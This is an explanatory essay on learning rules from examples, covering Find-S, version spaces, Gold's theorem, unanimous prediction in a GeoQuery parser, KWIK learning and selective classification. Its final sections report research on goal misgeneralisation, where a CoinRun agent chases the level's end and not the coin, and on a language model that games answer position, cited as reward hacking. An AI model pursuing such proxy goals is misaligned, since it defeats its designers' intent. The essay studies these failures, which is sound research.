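Let c be Aldo's actual rule and h the rule that Find-S returns. If the labels are correct, c accepts every "yes" day in the sample. Suppose also that c is in the hypothesis class and that the class has a single most specific rule that fits the "yes" days. Then h is that rule, and every other rule in the class that fits those days, including c, accepts everything that h accepts. False positives are therefore impossible. Find-S can also ignore "no" days, because c rejects them and so h must reject them too.

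This guarantee is stronger in one respect than the usual statistical ones, which cover only new cases from the same source as the examples. The proof does not depend on where the new days come from, so a planner could search all 96 days for the strangest one that h accepts, and Aldo would still enjoy it.

Aldo's example has a single most specific rule because the overlap of two "and" rules is itself an "and" rule. This would not be true if each rule could have only one condition, because "sunny" and "warm" both fit the four days and neither is narrower than the other. A learner that picked "sunny" would accept cold, sunny days, which would be false positives if Aldo cared only about warmth. Some classes have no narrowest rule at all. If the rules are numerical ranges that exclude their endpoints, such as 4.5 < x < 6.1, a learner can always shrink a range slightly without losing any examples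 inside it. Including the endpoints solves this problem.

The drawback is false negatives. If Aldo likes all warm days, Find-S wrongly rejects 40 of the 48 warm days. If he also needs sun and wind, a learner that chose "any warm day" would wrongly accept 40. The proof doesn't show which mistake is worse, and Mitchell's chapter leaves open whether anyone should prefer the most specific rule.

The chapter also ranks three learners by how much they assume. A rote learner stores the examples, assumes nothing and classifies only the four labelled days. Candidate elimination with a unanimous vote assumes that the right rule is in the hypothesis class and classifies 40 days. Find-S has the strongest bias of the three, because it also assumes that the answer for every day is no unless the labels show otherwise. This default lets it classify all 96 days.

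That bias suits tasks in which a false positive does serious harm. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) applies version spaces to automated planning, where a program must learn when an action will work. The learner sees the full state before each attempt, so the narrowest precondition for an action is the set of facts that were true every time the action succeeded. If every successful attempt to lift a block happened while a door was open, the learned model will require an open door. Plans based on this model always work, provided that the true preconditions are also a simple list of facts, but the planner misses many other valid plans.

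The general boundary, by contrast, gives a broad model that contains a valid plan if one exists, along with many plans that fail. Aineto and Scala found that an agent with both models could reason better early in learning than with the narrow one alone. One reason is that failed attempts tighten the broad model but do not change the narrow one.

### How the guarantee fails

A designer can ensure that Aldo's rule is in the class by allowing every possible set of days, of which there are 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸. The narrowest set that fits the labels is then days 1, 2 and 4, and the broadest is every day except day 3. Find-S still makes no false positives, but only because it memorises the positive examples and rejects every other day.

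A class that is too small causes a different problem. Suppose Aldo likes sunny and cloudy days, and the learner sees three days that are identical except for the sky: a sunny yes, a cloudy yes and a rainy no. To cover both "yes" days with an "and" rule, Find-S must put "?" for the sky. It then accepts the rainy day, although Aldo said no to it. Candidate elimination finds no rule that fits all three days, which at least reveals a problem. Without the rainy day, candidate elimination would not have detected a problem either.

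An example in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* shows how much of a learner's confidence can come from the hypothesis class. The learner predicts which articles a user will read, using four yes-or-no features that give 16 kinds of article. After five labels, only two rules are left: the user reads all crime articles, or only those that aren't local. These rules differ only on local crime articles, so the learner makes predictions about the other 12 kinds. For example, it predicts that the user will skip any music article that doesn't involve crime, even though it has never seen a label for one. If the user reads such an article, the version space becomes empty.

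The damage a wrong label does depends on whether it is a false yes or a false no. If Aldo mistakenly says yes to day 3, Find-S has to cover a cold, rainy day, so its rule becomes (?, ?, ?, Strong, Warm, ?). Day 4 then removes the condition on water, leaving (?, ?, ?, Strong, ?, ?), or any day with strong wind. That rule accepts 48 days, and at least 24 of them are false positives, whichever of the six earlier rules is right. The labels also give no sign of the error. Only this rule and "every day" fit them, and both accept every day with strong wind, so a learner that waits for a unanimous vote makes the same mistakes.

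Suppose that day 3 has its correct label and Aldo mistakenly labels day 2 no. Days 1 and 2 differ only in humidity, so every rule that fits them must require normal humidity. But day 4 is humid and labelled yes, so the version space becomes empty. Candidate elimination can't identify the wrong label. Find-S, however, ignores day 2 and arrives at (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, ?, ?) from days 1 and 4. Only a wrong yes can make the Find-S rule too general, though a wrong no can make it exclude some good days.

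In 1979, Mitchell proposed keeping every rule that contradicts no more than a fixed number of labels. With day 2 mislabelled and one error allowed, 82 rules remain, including all six from the original version space. No day satisfies all 82, so a learner that requires unanimity will never classify a day as positive. Hirsh (1994), in *Generalizing Version Spaces*, also relaxed strict consistency, which allowed for small errors in measured attributes such as temperature.

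### Why positive examples cannot correct a rule that is too broad

Learners often see only examples of what is right. Children, for instance, hear many sentences but few explicit corrections. A positive example will eventually fall outside a rule that is too narrow, but none can contradict a rule that is too broad, because that rule already accepts everything the correct one accepts. If a learner sees only days 1, 2 and 4, the rule "Aldo enjoys every day" fits perfectly, and it would still fit after any number of further days that Aldo enjoyed.

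*Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) traces the formal study of this problem to a 1967 paper by E. Mark Gold. In Gold's model, a teacher presents the sentences of a language one at a time, in any order and with repeats. The learner guesses a language after each sentence. It succeeds if, after a finite number of wrong guesses, it guesses the right language and never changes that guess. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

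Odd numbers can stand in for sentences. Suppose the class contains "all positive odd numbers" and every finite set of them, and a learner succeeds on all the finite sets. The teacher repeats 3 until the learner guesses {3}, which it must eventually do, since {3} could be the whole set. The teacher then adds 5 and repeats both numbers until the learner guesses {3, 5}, and continues this way with the other odd numbers. Every positive odd number eventually appears, so this is a fair presentation of the infinite set, but the learner never stops changing its guess. It could avoid this by guessing "all positive odd numbers" at some point, but if the target is only the finite set presented so far, no later example will correct that guess.

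Negative examples remove the difficulty. The learner can guess "all positive odd numbers" until one of them is labelled "no", and then guess exactly the numbers labelled "yes" so far.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which classes a learner can identify from positive examples alone. Each set in the class needs a "tell-tale", a finite collection of its members that no proper subset of it in the class also contains, and the learner needs a procedure for listing that collection. Once the learner has seen a set's whole tell-tale, it can guess that set without risking a guess that is too broad. In Gold's class the infinite set has no tell-tale, because any finite collection of odd numbers is itself a smaller set in the class. All of Aldo's rules have one. For example, days 1 and 4 are a tell-tale for (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, ?, ?). They agree only on sun, warm air and strong wind, so any "and"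 rule that accepts both of them accepts all eight days that this rule covers.

A learner that changes its guess only when an example contradicts it cannot correct a guess that is too broad, so it must never make one. This restriction prevents it from identifying some classes, which a learner can identify only if it sometimes guesses too broadly and then narrows its guess without having been contradicted.

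The corresponding idea in linguistics is the subset principle, which Robert Berwick proposed in 1985. It holds that a learner should choose the smallest language that fits the sentences it has heard, much as Find-S does with rules. Johnson (2004) describes a further argument that if children get no negative information, some mechanism must stop them from adopting too large a language. This mechanism would seem to be specific to language and not learned, so the argument concludes that it must be innate. Many people regard Gold's theorem as the mathematical form of this argument, although Johnson notes that they disagree about what the theorem proves.

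Children do overgeneralise, however. English-speaking children go through a period of saying "goed", and they stop even when nobody corrects them. They may stop because they keep hearing "went" where they expect "goed".

### Treating missing examples as evidence

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum turned this kind of inference into a formula in the late 1990s. If a teacher picks n examples at random from the cases that a rule accepts, and the rule accepts |h| cases, then

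P(examples | rule) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ

If the rule excludes any of the examples, their probability under that rule is zero. Among rules that fit all the examples, smaller ones make the examples more probable, and this advantage, known as the size principle, grows with each new example.

Suppose that Aldo picked days 1, 2 and 4 at random from the days he enjoys, and that day 3 serves only to exclude rules. The three "yes" days have a probability of (1/8)³, or 1 in 512, under the narrowest surviving rule. Under "any warm day" the probability is (1/48)³, or 1 in 110,592, 216 times smaller. If all six rules were equally likely at the start, then after these three days the narrowest has a probability of 76 per cent, the two rules that accept 16 days have just under 10 per cent each, and "any warm day" has less than half a per cent. The chance that Aldo will enjoy day C, which three of the six rules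 accept, is one in nine.

None of the six rules has been refuted, so a broad rule can always regain probability if the right examples turn up. A single cloudy, warm "yes" day would eliminate every rule that requires sun. Without such a day, if one rule accepts twice as many days as another, ten "yes" days reduce the odds of the broader rule against the narrower one by a factor of 1,024.

People seem to reason similarly. Tenenbaum told participants that a computer program accepted certain numbers between 1 and 100, and asked which others it would accept. After seeing only the number 16, they spread their guesses widely. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, most accepted the other powers of two and little else, although the examples also fitted "even numbers". There are 50 even numbers and six powers of two from 2 to 64, so the size principle favours the powers of two by a factor of (50/6)⁴, or about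 4,800.

The same reasoning avoids the limits set by Gold's theorem, which allows the teacher to present the examples in the least helpful order. If the examples are instead drawn at random by a suitable method, a learner can identify from positive examples alone, with probability 1, any class that it could identify from positive and negative examples together.

All this depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone noted the weather on four days and then asked Aldo whether he enjoyed them, the same four days would have come up whatever his rule was. All six rules then explain the labels equally well, and the chance that he will enjoy day C goes back to a half. The table looks more like this kind of record, since it includes a day he didn't enjoy. A learner that wrongly assumes the examples were chosen to be helpful will be too sure of the narrow rule.

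The size principle also favours memorising wherever the hypothesis class allows it. The set that contains only days 1, 2 and 4 makes those days (8/3)³, or about 19, times as probable as the narrowest "and" rule does. To generalise at all, a Bayesian learner must give such arbitrary sets a much lower prior probability, usually by favouring simple rules. If it favours simple rules too strongly, it will need many more examples before it gives up one that is too broad.

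## Answering only when every consistent hypothesis agrees: the GeoQuery parser

A learner that can abstain does not need to determine whether narrow rules are more likely than broad ones. It can answer when all the rules that fit its training examples agree and output "don't know" otherwise, as candidate elimination did for Aldo. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) calls this the unanimity principle and applies it to the harder task of turning English questions about US geography into database queries. The paper's opening example is a user who asks how many painkillers to take, where "don't know" is a much better reply than a wrong number.

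### Working out "area of Ohio"

The system treats a question as a bag of words and a query as a bag of symbols called predicates, ignoring the order in both. Each word contributes some predicates, possibly none, and it always contributes the same ones. The query is the sum of these contributions. A training example pairs a question with its query but does not show which word contributed which predicate. Suppose there are three examples:

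- "cities in Iowa" gives city, IA
- "cities in Ohio" gives city, OH
- "area of Iowa" gives area, IA

The word "Iowa" must contribute IA, because if "cities" or "in" did, IA would also appear in the query for cities in Ohio. Similarly, "Ohio" contributes OH, and neither name contributes anything else. But the examples don't determine whether "city" comes from "cities" or "in", or whether "area" comes from "area" or "of", so four mappings fit the examples.

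| Source of "area" | Source of "city" | Query for "area of Ohio" | Query for "cities of Ohio" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "area" | the word "cities" | area, OH | city, OH |
| the word "area" | the word "in" | area, OH | OH |
| the word "of" | the word "cities" | area, OH | area, city, OH |
| the word "of" | the word "in" | area, OH | area, OH |

All four mappings give the same query for "area of Ohio", so the system can answer without determining what "of" contributes. It abstains on "cities of Ohio", which any English speaker would understand, because the mappings give four different queries.

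Simple arithmetic gives the same result. Counting words,

area of Ohio = cities in Ohio − cities in Iowa + area of Iowa

because "cities", "in" and "Iowa" cancel. The same sum on the queries is (city + OH) − (city + IA) + (area + IA), which leaves area + OH. Every mapping adds up the contributions of the words, so any mapping that fits the three examples must give this answer. Khani and colleagues prove a general version for mappings whose contributions can be any real numbers, including negative ones. Such mappings all agree on a question exactly when it is a sum of multiples of the training questions. "Cities of Ohio" is not, because "cities" never appears in the training questions without "in".

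As with Find-S, the guarantee does not depend on where new questions come from. In a test on artificial data, the researchers generated many random training sets and picked the one that most favoured their system over a conventional method, which found a single best-fitting mapping and abstained when unsure. The conventional method fell short of 100 per cent precision on that set. The researchers also picked the set that was worst for their own system, and there the system answered fewer questions but still made no mistakes.

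### Why two random mappings are enough

With hundreds of words and dozens of predicates, a program can't list all the consistent mappings. Khani and colleagues avoid having to list them by letting a word contribute a fraction of a predicate, which makes no linguistic sense but simplifies the geometry.

In the Iowa example, let the word "area" contribute a share p of the area predicate and "of" contribute the remaining 1 − p. Let "cities" contribute a share q of the city predicate and "in" contribute the remaining 1 − q. Any p and q between 0 and 1 fit the examples, so the consistent mappings form a square, and the four mappings in the table are its corners.

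For "area of Ohio", every mapping in the square gives p + (1 − p) = 1 copy of the area predicate. For the clipped question "area Ohio", a mapping gives p copies, so two mappings agree only if they have the same p, which puts them on the same line across the square. Suppose we pick one mapping from inside the square and a second at random from a small disc around it. A line has no area, so the chance that the second mapping is on the same line as the first is zero. If the two agree on a question, then it is practically certain that all mappings in the square agree.

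The randomness matters because the mappings in the first two rows of the table agree on "area Ohio", since both take the predicate from the word "area", but the other two disagree with them.

The argument works in any number of dimensions. The consistent mappings form a convex set, and those that match the first mapping on a disputed question are a thin slice of it. Training therefore finds the two mappings by solving a single optimisation problem, and answering a question only requires applying both. If fractions were not allowed, the system would have to solve two much harder problems for every question. The extra mappings that fractions allow can only add disagreements, so they may cause more abstentions but no errors.

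### Results on GeoQuery

GeoQuery is a standard set of 880 questions, such as "what river runs through the most states", paired with their queries. Khani and colleagues used 600 for training and 280 for testing. Real questions violate the assumption that a word always contributes the same predicates. For example, "largest" means longest in "largest river" and biggest in "largest city", so they used pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. One predicate also appears in every query unless the question contains a proper noun. Words that only add predicates cannot produce this pattern, so the experiments allowed negative contributions, which let a proper noun cancel the predicate. This enlarged the hypothesis class and brought it closer to realisability.

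The system's precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 100 per cent at every size of training set. With all 600 examples, it recovered the right predicates for 70 per cent of the test questions. It then had to assemble them into a full query, and in 84 per cent of these cases only one arrangement was compatible with the training data. It abstained on the rest, so its recall on full queries, the share of all questions it answered correctly, was 59 per cent.

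That is about 165 right answers, no wrong ones and 115 abstentions. The best parser at the time had 91.1 per cent precision and recall, which on 280 questions would mean about 255 right answers and 25 wrong ones. The comparison is rough because the other parsers relied on more hand-designed features. The two approaches can also be combined, so that the unanimous system certifies 59 per cent of the answers and people check the rest.

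The proof of perfect precision does not cover these results, because its assumptions are false for real English. The observed precision was 100 per cent, but 165 correct answers in a row are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.8 per cent. The result is still impressive for a system with such a crude model of language.

Identifying the questions the system can already answer also helps in choosing which others to label. When the researchers labelled only the training questions that were not combinations of earlier ones, they needed half as many labels to reach the same recall.

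### Allowing for wrong labels

Mitchell's idea of tolerating a fixed number of wrong labels also works here. If an annotator added or deleted at most a known number of predicates in the training queries, the system keeps every mapping that differs from the labels by no more than that number. Unanimous answers are still correct, but the system keeps more mappings, so the safe set, the questions on which they all agree, is smaller.

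The loss can be severe with little data. If one mistake is possible in the Iowa example, the system can't rule out a mapping in which "Ohio" contributes nothing, since that mapping disagrees only with the OH in "cities in Ohio". The mapping turns "area of Ohio" into a query with no mention of Ohio, so the system has to abstain. Labelling each of the three questions twice would rule this mapping out if the two sets of labels matched, because a mapping that got one predicate wrong would then disagree with two labels, more than the one allowed.

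This method needs whole-number mappings. If fractions are allowed and the limit on mistakes leaves any slack, any contribution can change slightly without exceeding the limit, so the mappings never agree on anything. Khani and colleagues suggest using the slower whole-number method once, to remove any training example that the others do not confirm, and then applying the fast method to the rest. For GeoQuery they used a simpler filter with no guarantee, which dropped the examples that the best-fitting mapping could not reproduce. Someone must also choose the limit, and setting it too low may exclude the true mapping.

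### Why no error-free strategy can answer more

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) had already given a general theory of such learners. It studied selective classification, in which a yes-or-no classifier may abstain. Its consistent selective strategy is the unanimous vote that classified 40 of Aldo's 96 days. This strategy never errs if the labels are correct and the right rule is in the class, because the right rule is then one of those that must agree.

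They also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee has greater coverage. Suppose another strategy answers yes on day C, where three of Aldo's six surviving rules give yes and three give no. Aldo's actual rule could be any of the three that give no. He would then still have given the same four labels, so the strategy would still answer yes and be wrong.

A program can apply the strategy without listing any rules. It adds the new case to the training data with the label "yes" and checks whether some rule still fits, then does the same with "no". If some rule fits with each label, the program abstains. Fast methods for this check exist for linear classifiers, which separate the two kinds of case with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions.

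How much will such a learner answer? For a finite class of |H| rules and m random examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

If there are fewer possible cases than rules, the number of cases replaces |H|. The proof is like the one for ordinary learning, but it counts groups of rules instead of single rules. If the rules in a group disagree on more than a share ε of cases, each random example has at least that chance of dividing the group, and its label then eliminates some of the members. The whole group therefore survives m examples with probability at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^|H| groups, so the chance that at least one such group survives is at most 2^|H| e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives the bound.

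Counting groups greatly increases the number of labels required. With a million rules, an ordinary learner needed 169 labels to be 95 per cent sure of erring on at most one case in ten. The formula requires about 6.9 million labels for the same confidence that an error-free learner answers at least nine cases in ten. If each rule accepts exactly one case, every "no" eliminates only one rule. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that such a class can require at least 1.25 million labels, so the high requirement is not just a weakness of the proof.

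### When coverage falls to zero

No such bound is possible for infinite classes in general. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a case in which a linear classifier has to abstain on everything, however many labels it has. The positive cases lie on one arc and the negative cases on another, and the arcs bulge towards each other across a gap. Between any two labelled points on the same arc, the curve extends beyond the straight line that joins them, so a linear boundary can put an unlabelled point there on the other side while still classifying every labelled point correctly. The consistent classifiers therefore disagree about every new point, and the coverage is zero.

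This problem does not arise when the cases come from a mixture of Gaussians, which forms a fixed number of bell-shaped clouds. Only the outermost points of each class constrain the boundary. Most points in a bell-shaped cloud lie well inside it, whereas every point on the arcs is an outermost one. With d features and m labelled cases, the share of cases on which the learner abstains shrinks at least as fast as (log m)^(d²)/m, up to a factor that does not depend on m. Coverage therefore approaches 100 per cent as m grows.

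This can take a very long time. With ten features the numerator is (log m)^100, which is larger than m until m reaches about 10^281. The bound is therefore of no practical use there, though actual coverage may be much better. Only the coverage depends on the cases forming bell-shaped clouds. If they are distributed differently, the learner abstains more often but still makes no mistakes.

### Counting the "don't know" answers

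Coverage is a share of cases from some fixed source, but an agent's own actions can change which cases it meets. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed a standard called KWIK learning, in which an adversary may choose every case. The learner must either answer accurately or say "don't know", and it sees the right answer only after saying "don't know". A single wrong answer counts as failure, and the aim is to limit the total number of "don't know" responses.

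With N deterministic hypotheses, one of which is right, and correct labels, the learner outputs "don't know" at most N − 1 times. It does so only when two surviving hypotheses disagree, and the label then eliminates at least one of them. The right hypothesis always survives, so at most N − 1 can be eliminated. Aldo's learner has six rules left, so it will output "don't know" at most five more times, whatever days come up.

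One of the paper's examples is a bar with n regular customers. One customer starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who either of them is and wants to predict which groups of customers will have a fight. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner needs to say "don't know" at most 89 times.

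Li and colleagues wanted such learners for agents that explore. In another example, an agent travels repeatedly through a small network and learns the cost of each road from three features. After one trip on the middle route, which costs 13, it can fit weights that predict a cost of 14 for the top route. It then keeps to the middle route and never discovers that the top one costs 12. A KWIK learner uses the same arithmetic as the GeoQuery parser. It can work out the cost of a road with features (0, 1, 1) by subtracting the cost of (1, 0, 0) from that of (1, 1, 1), both of which it has seen. But the top route includes a road whose features are not a combination of any it has seen, so the agent recognises that it can't work out the cost. It then tries the route to find out, which is sensible only if a bad route does little harm. Where one trial could be disastrous, a human mentor might have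 to act instead.

A learner must answer "don't know" more often when outcomes are random, because one observation no longer eliminates a hypothesis. By the standard calculation, it needs 185 such answers to estimate a biased coin's probability of landing heads to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence.

The promise of no mistakes at all attracted alignment researchers. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) cite KWIK as a precedent for the guarantees they want. They retell a parable about an army's neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American tanks on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise brightness. A better learner would notice that it had never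 seen a Soviet tank under cloud and would ask about such cases.

### The price of certainty

A limit of N − 1 "don't know" answers is practical only when N, the number of hypotheses, is small. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) considers a learner that must find the single positive case among all combinations of n yes-or-no features. Each negative example eliminates only one hypothesis, so a KWIK learner may have to say "don't know" 2^n − 1 times, over a billion for 30 features. A learner that guessed "no" until it was corrected would make only one mistake.

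For rules that join conditions with "and", like Aldo's, Li and colleagues report that a learner that guesses "no" when uncertain makes at most n + 1 mistakes with n features, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) "don't know" answers. With 40 features, that means at most 41 mistakes, compared with about a million questions for the teacher. The mistakes are all false negatives, because the learner guesses only "no". Keeping to the narrowest rule may therefore be far better than abstaining when a false negative does little harm.

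Allowing even one mistake can greatly reduce how often a learner must say "don't know". *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes a relaxed version of KWIK that permits a fixed number of errors, which Sayedi and colleagues introduced in 2010. With a million yes-or-no hypotheses and one permitted error, the learner can answer with the majority when at most 1,000 surviving hypotheses disagree with it, and otherwise say "don't know". Each "don't know" eliminates more than 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner says it fewer than 1,000 times before any mistake. If the majority is ever wrong, at most 1,000 hypotheses remain, and the learner can finish without further errors by saying "don't know" at most 999 more times. The total is under 2,000, compared with up to 999,999 for a learner that may never err. Whether this reduction justifies allowing a mistake depends on how bad the mistake could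 be.

All these figures assume realisability, meaning that the class contains the true rule. With no assumption about the true rule, the no free lunch theorem applies, and a learner that must never err has to ask about each of the 2^n combinations once, whatever the problem. A small class that lacks the true rule is worse, since its rules can all agree on a wrong answer.

Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, studied a weaker assumption, that the class contains at least an approximation to the truth. They found that learning can be substantially slower than under the standard assumption, even in simple problems. *Online Learning with Abstention* instead drops the guarantee of no mistakes. It assigns separate penalties to errors and abstentions, and limits how far the learner's total penalty can exceed that of the best hypothesis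 in the class.

MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2017 write-up of a talk, lists realisability as one of KWIK's main problems, because the real world is too complicated to be among the hypotheses a learner can hold. It also says KWIK works only for very simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions of a few variables.

### How far practical classifiers fall short

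Neural networks are not such a class, and classifiers built from them do not check for unanimity. They usually give each answer a confidence score and abstain when it is below a threshold. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such classifiers with an ideal that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If a classifier is right on 80 per cent of cases, its ideal version can answer those 80 per cent without error. If it answers 90 per cent, it has to include some wrong answers, and its accuracy falls to 80/90, or 89 per cent. Real classifiers make errors even when they answer a much smaller share of cases.

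Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to five sources:

- Some cases have no certain right answer.
- The model may be too simple to represent the best rule.
- Its confidence scores may rank wrong answers above right ones.
- A finite sample gives only a rough estimate of where to set the threshold.
- Training may be imperfect, or the cases in use may differ from those in training.

Their experiments, mostly on images, support this account. The gap was larger for simpler networks and for photographs that human annotators had labelled inconsistently.

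A common remedy is calibration, which adjusts the scores so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. This makes the scores more accurate but hardly narrows the gap. For example, correcting a classifier's 95 per cent to 80 and its 90 per cent to 70 leaves the cases in the same order, so at any given coverage the system still answers the same ones. Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, can change the order slightly when there are more than two possible answers, but it left the gap largely unchanged in the tests.

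Averaging five networks trained from different random starting points closed more of the gap than any other method tested, because it changes the ranking. The ensemble is a little like a version space, since its members can all fit the training data and still disagree about a new case. But two random mappings were enough for the GeoQuery parser only because they came from a convex set that contained every consistent mapping. Agreement among five networks from the same training procedure doesn't guarantee that every consistent hypothesis agrees. For example, all five might learn to classify the tank photographs by brightness, and they would then agree that an American tank in sunshine is Soviet.

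Distribution shift widened the gap in every setting that Rabanser and Papernot tested, including digitally corrupted photographs and cancer images from a different hospital. As the shift grew, the classifiers gave high confidence scores to more of their wrong answers, so abstaining on low scores no longer removed the errors.

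## Training that fits two goals at once: the CoinRun agent

Several goals can fit the rewards a reinforcement-learning agent has received, just as several rules can fit a set of labels. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. Hitting an obstacle or running out of time after 1,000 steps ends the level.

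### What happened when the coin moved

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun. The coin was always at the end of the level, so getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same reward. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random place that it could reach. The agent still dodged the monsters and ran to the end, but it generally ignored the coin, picking it up only when it was in the way.

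Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* test on 50,000 levels, and their agent failed to get the coin in 41 per cent of them. This failure rate understates the problem, because many of the coins were on the agent's route. A simple script that only moved right and sometimes jumped failed in 44.5 per cent.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures in which 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of the levels had a randomly placed coin. Just 2 per cent cut the failure rate to about a third of its original value, and higher percentages reduced it further. Like the query about 9 in the number example, these levels distinguish the two goals, because they are the only ones on which the goals earn different rewards. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level still learned to collect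 them anywhere.

### Why the goal failed and not the skill

Most systems that break down in a new situation stop doing anything useful. The CoinRun agent kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Koch and colleagues consider this more dangerous than incompetence, which causes accidents, because a more capable system can do more damage when it pursues the wrong goal.

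The problem was not a badly written reward either. A system that exploits such a reward scores high for behaviour its designers dislike, but the CoinRun agent scored low on the moved-coin levels under the same reward used to train it.

To make the distinction between goal and skill precise, the researchers compared two explanations of a path through a small grid. Either an agent was heading for some square, or a device was reacting to whatever was in front of it by a fixed rule. When a path led to the place where the goal used to be, the "agent" explanation had a probability of 0.9999. For a path that mostly wandered at random after a change of starting point, the probability was 0.07. This definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires that the agent receive low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it does not specify how low.

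The CoinRun agent's network had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. This suggests that the critic had learned the goal "reach the end wall". When the researchers made that wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of it, but the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned "move right". So at least three goals fitted the training levels (get the coin, reach the end wall and move right), and the actor and critic had apparently learned different wrong ones. Correcting the critic might therefore not be enough to correct the agent's behaviour.

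Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to "move right" because it is such a simple pattern of actions. The same kind of bias favoured "odd". Other biases appeared in other games. An agent trained to reach a yellow gem later had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and nearly always chose the star. In another game, the agent used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good strategy. When keys became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests.

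Language models can fail in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always A. Every label was correct, but the model learned to choose answers by their position. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats emergent misalignment as a related case of unintended generalisation.

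### Searching a network for rival hypotheses

A designer who has noticed the ambiguity can easily add levels with moved coins. Listing the version space, meaning every hypothesis that fits the training data, would reveal an ambiguity that nobody had noticed, but a neural network has far too many hypotheses to list. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) offers the nearest practical substitute, a method called DivDis that trains one network to produce several rival answers.

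Their running example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can label them all correctly by looking at the animal or at the background. DivDis gives the network two or more output layers, called heads, which share the rest of the network. It also needs unlabelled photographs from the situation in which the system will work, including some cows on sand. Training then minimises

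L = Σᵢ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(fᵢ)

The first term penalises each head fᵢ for errors on the labelled photographs. The second term, the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs, measures how much knowing one head's answer helps predict the other's. The third penalises a head whose proportion of "cow" answers differs from the proportion the designer expects.

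Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If both heads classify by background, they always agree, and their mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69. It is also 0.69 if the second head always gives the opposite answer to the first, because each answer can still be predicted from the other. This is why the method doesn't simply reward disagreement. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, they agree half the time and the mutual information is zero. A head that answered "cow" to every unlabelled photograph would also make the mutual information zero, but the third term discourages that.

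In the second stage, a person labels a few of the photographs on which the heads differ most, and the system keeps the head that gets the most right. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert could be enough to choose between the heads.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a set of bird photographs called Waterbirds, modified so that every water bird in the training data had water behind it and every land bird had land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

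| Method | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble of two networks | 34.8% |
| The same, using a few labels to choose the better network | 36.0% |
| DivDis with two heads | 82.4% |

The second row shows that the labels helped little until the networks differed in the right way. It also supports the concern that networks trained in the same way can share a mistake. DivDis did better with four labels from the new situation than two rival methods did with 128. On tumour images from a hospital absent from the labelled data, it was 90.4 per cent accurate, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best alternative.

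DivDis did less well on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in a standard test where the misleading feature did not perfectly predict the label. Its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0 per cent. A rival method, JTT, reached 81.1 per cent when tuned with group labels, but only 40.6 per cent when tuned without them.

The hypotheses the heads find depend on the unlabelled data. Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers who repeated the CoinRun test, gives an example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). Each training image shows either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either zero would also distinguish the classes. Unlabelled images of a zero above a one would lead the heads to separate top from bottom. Images that joined the left half of one digit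 to the right half of another would lead them to separate different features. Without such mixed images, the unlabelled data give the heads no signal for separating the features.

A handful of heads also can't cover every consistent hypothesis, so their agreement guarantees no more than that of an ensemble of reward models.

### Extending concepts instead of keeping them narrow

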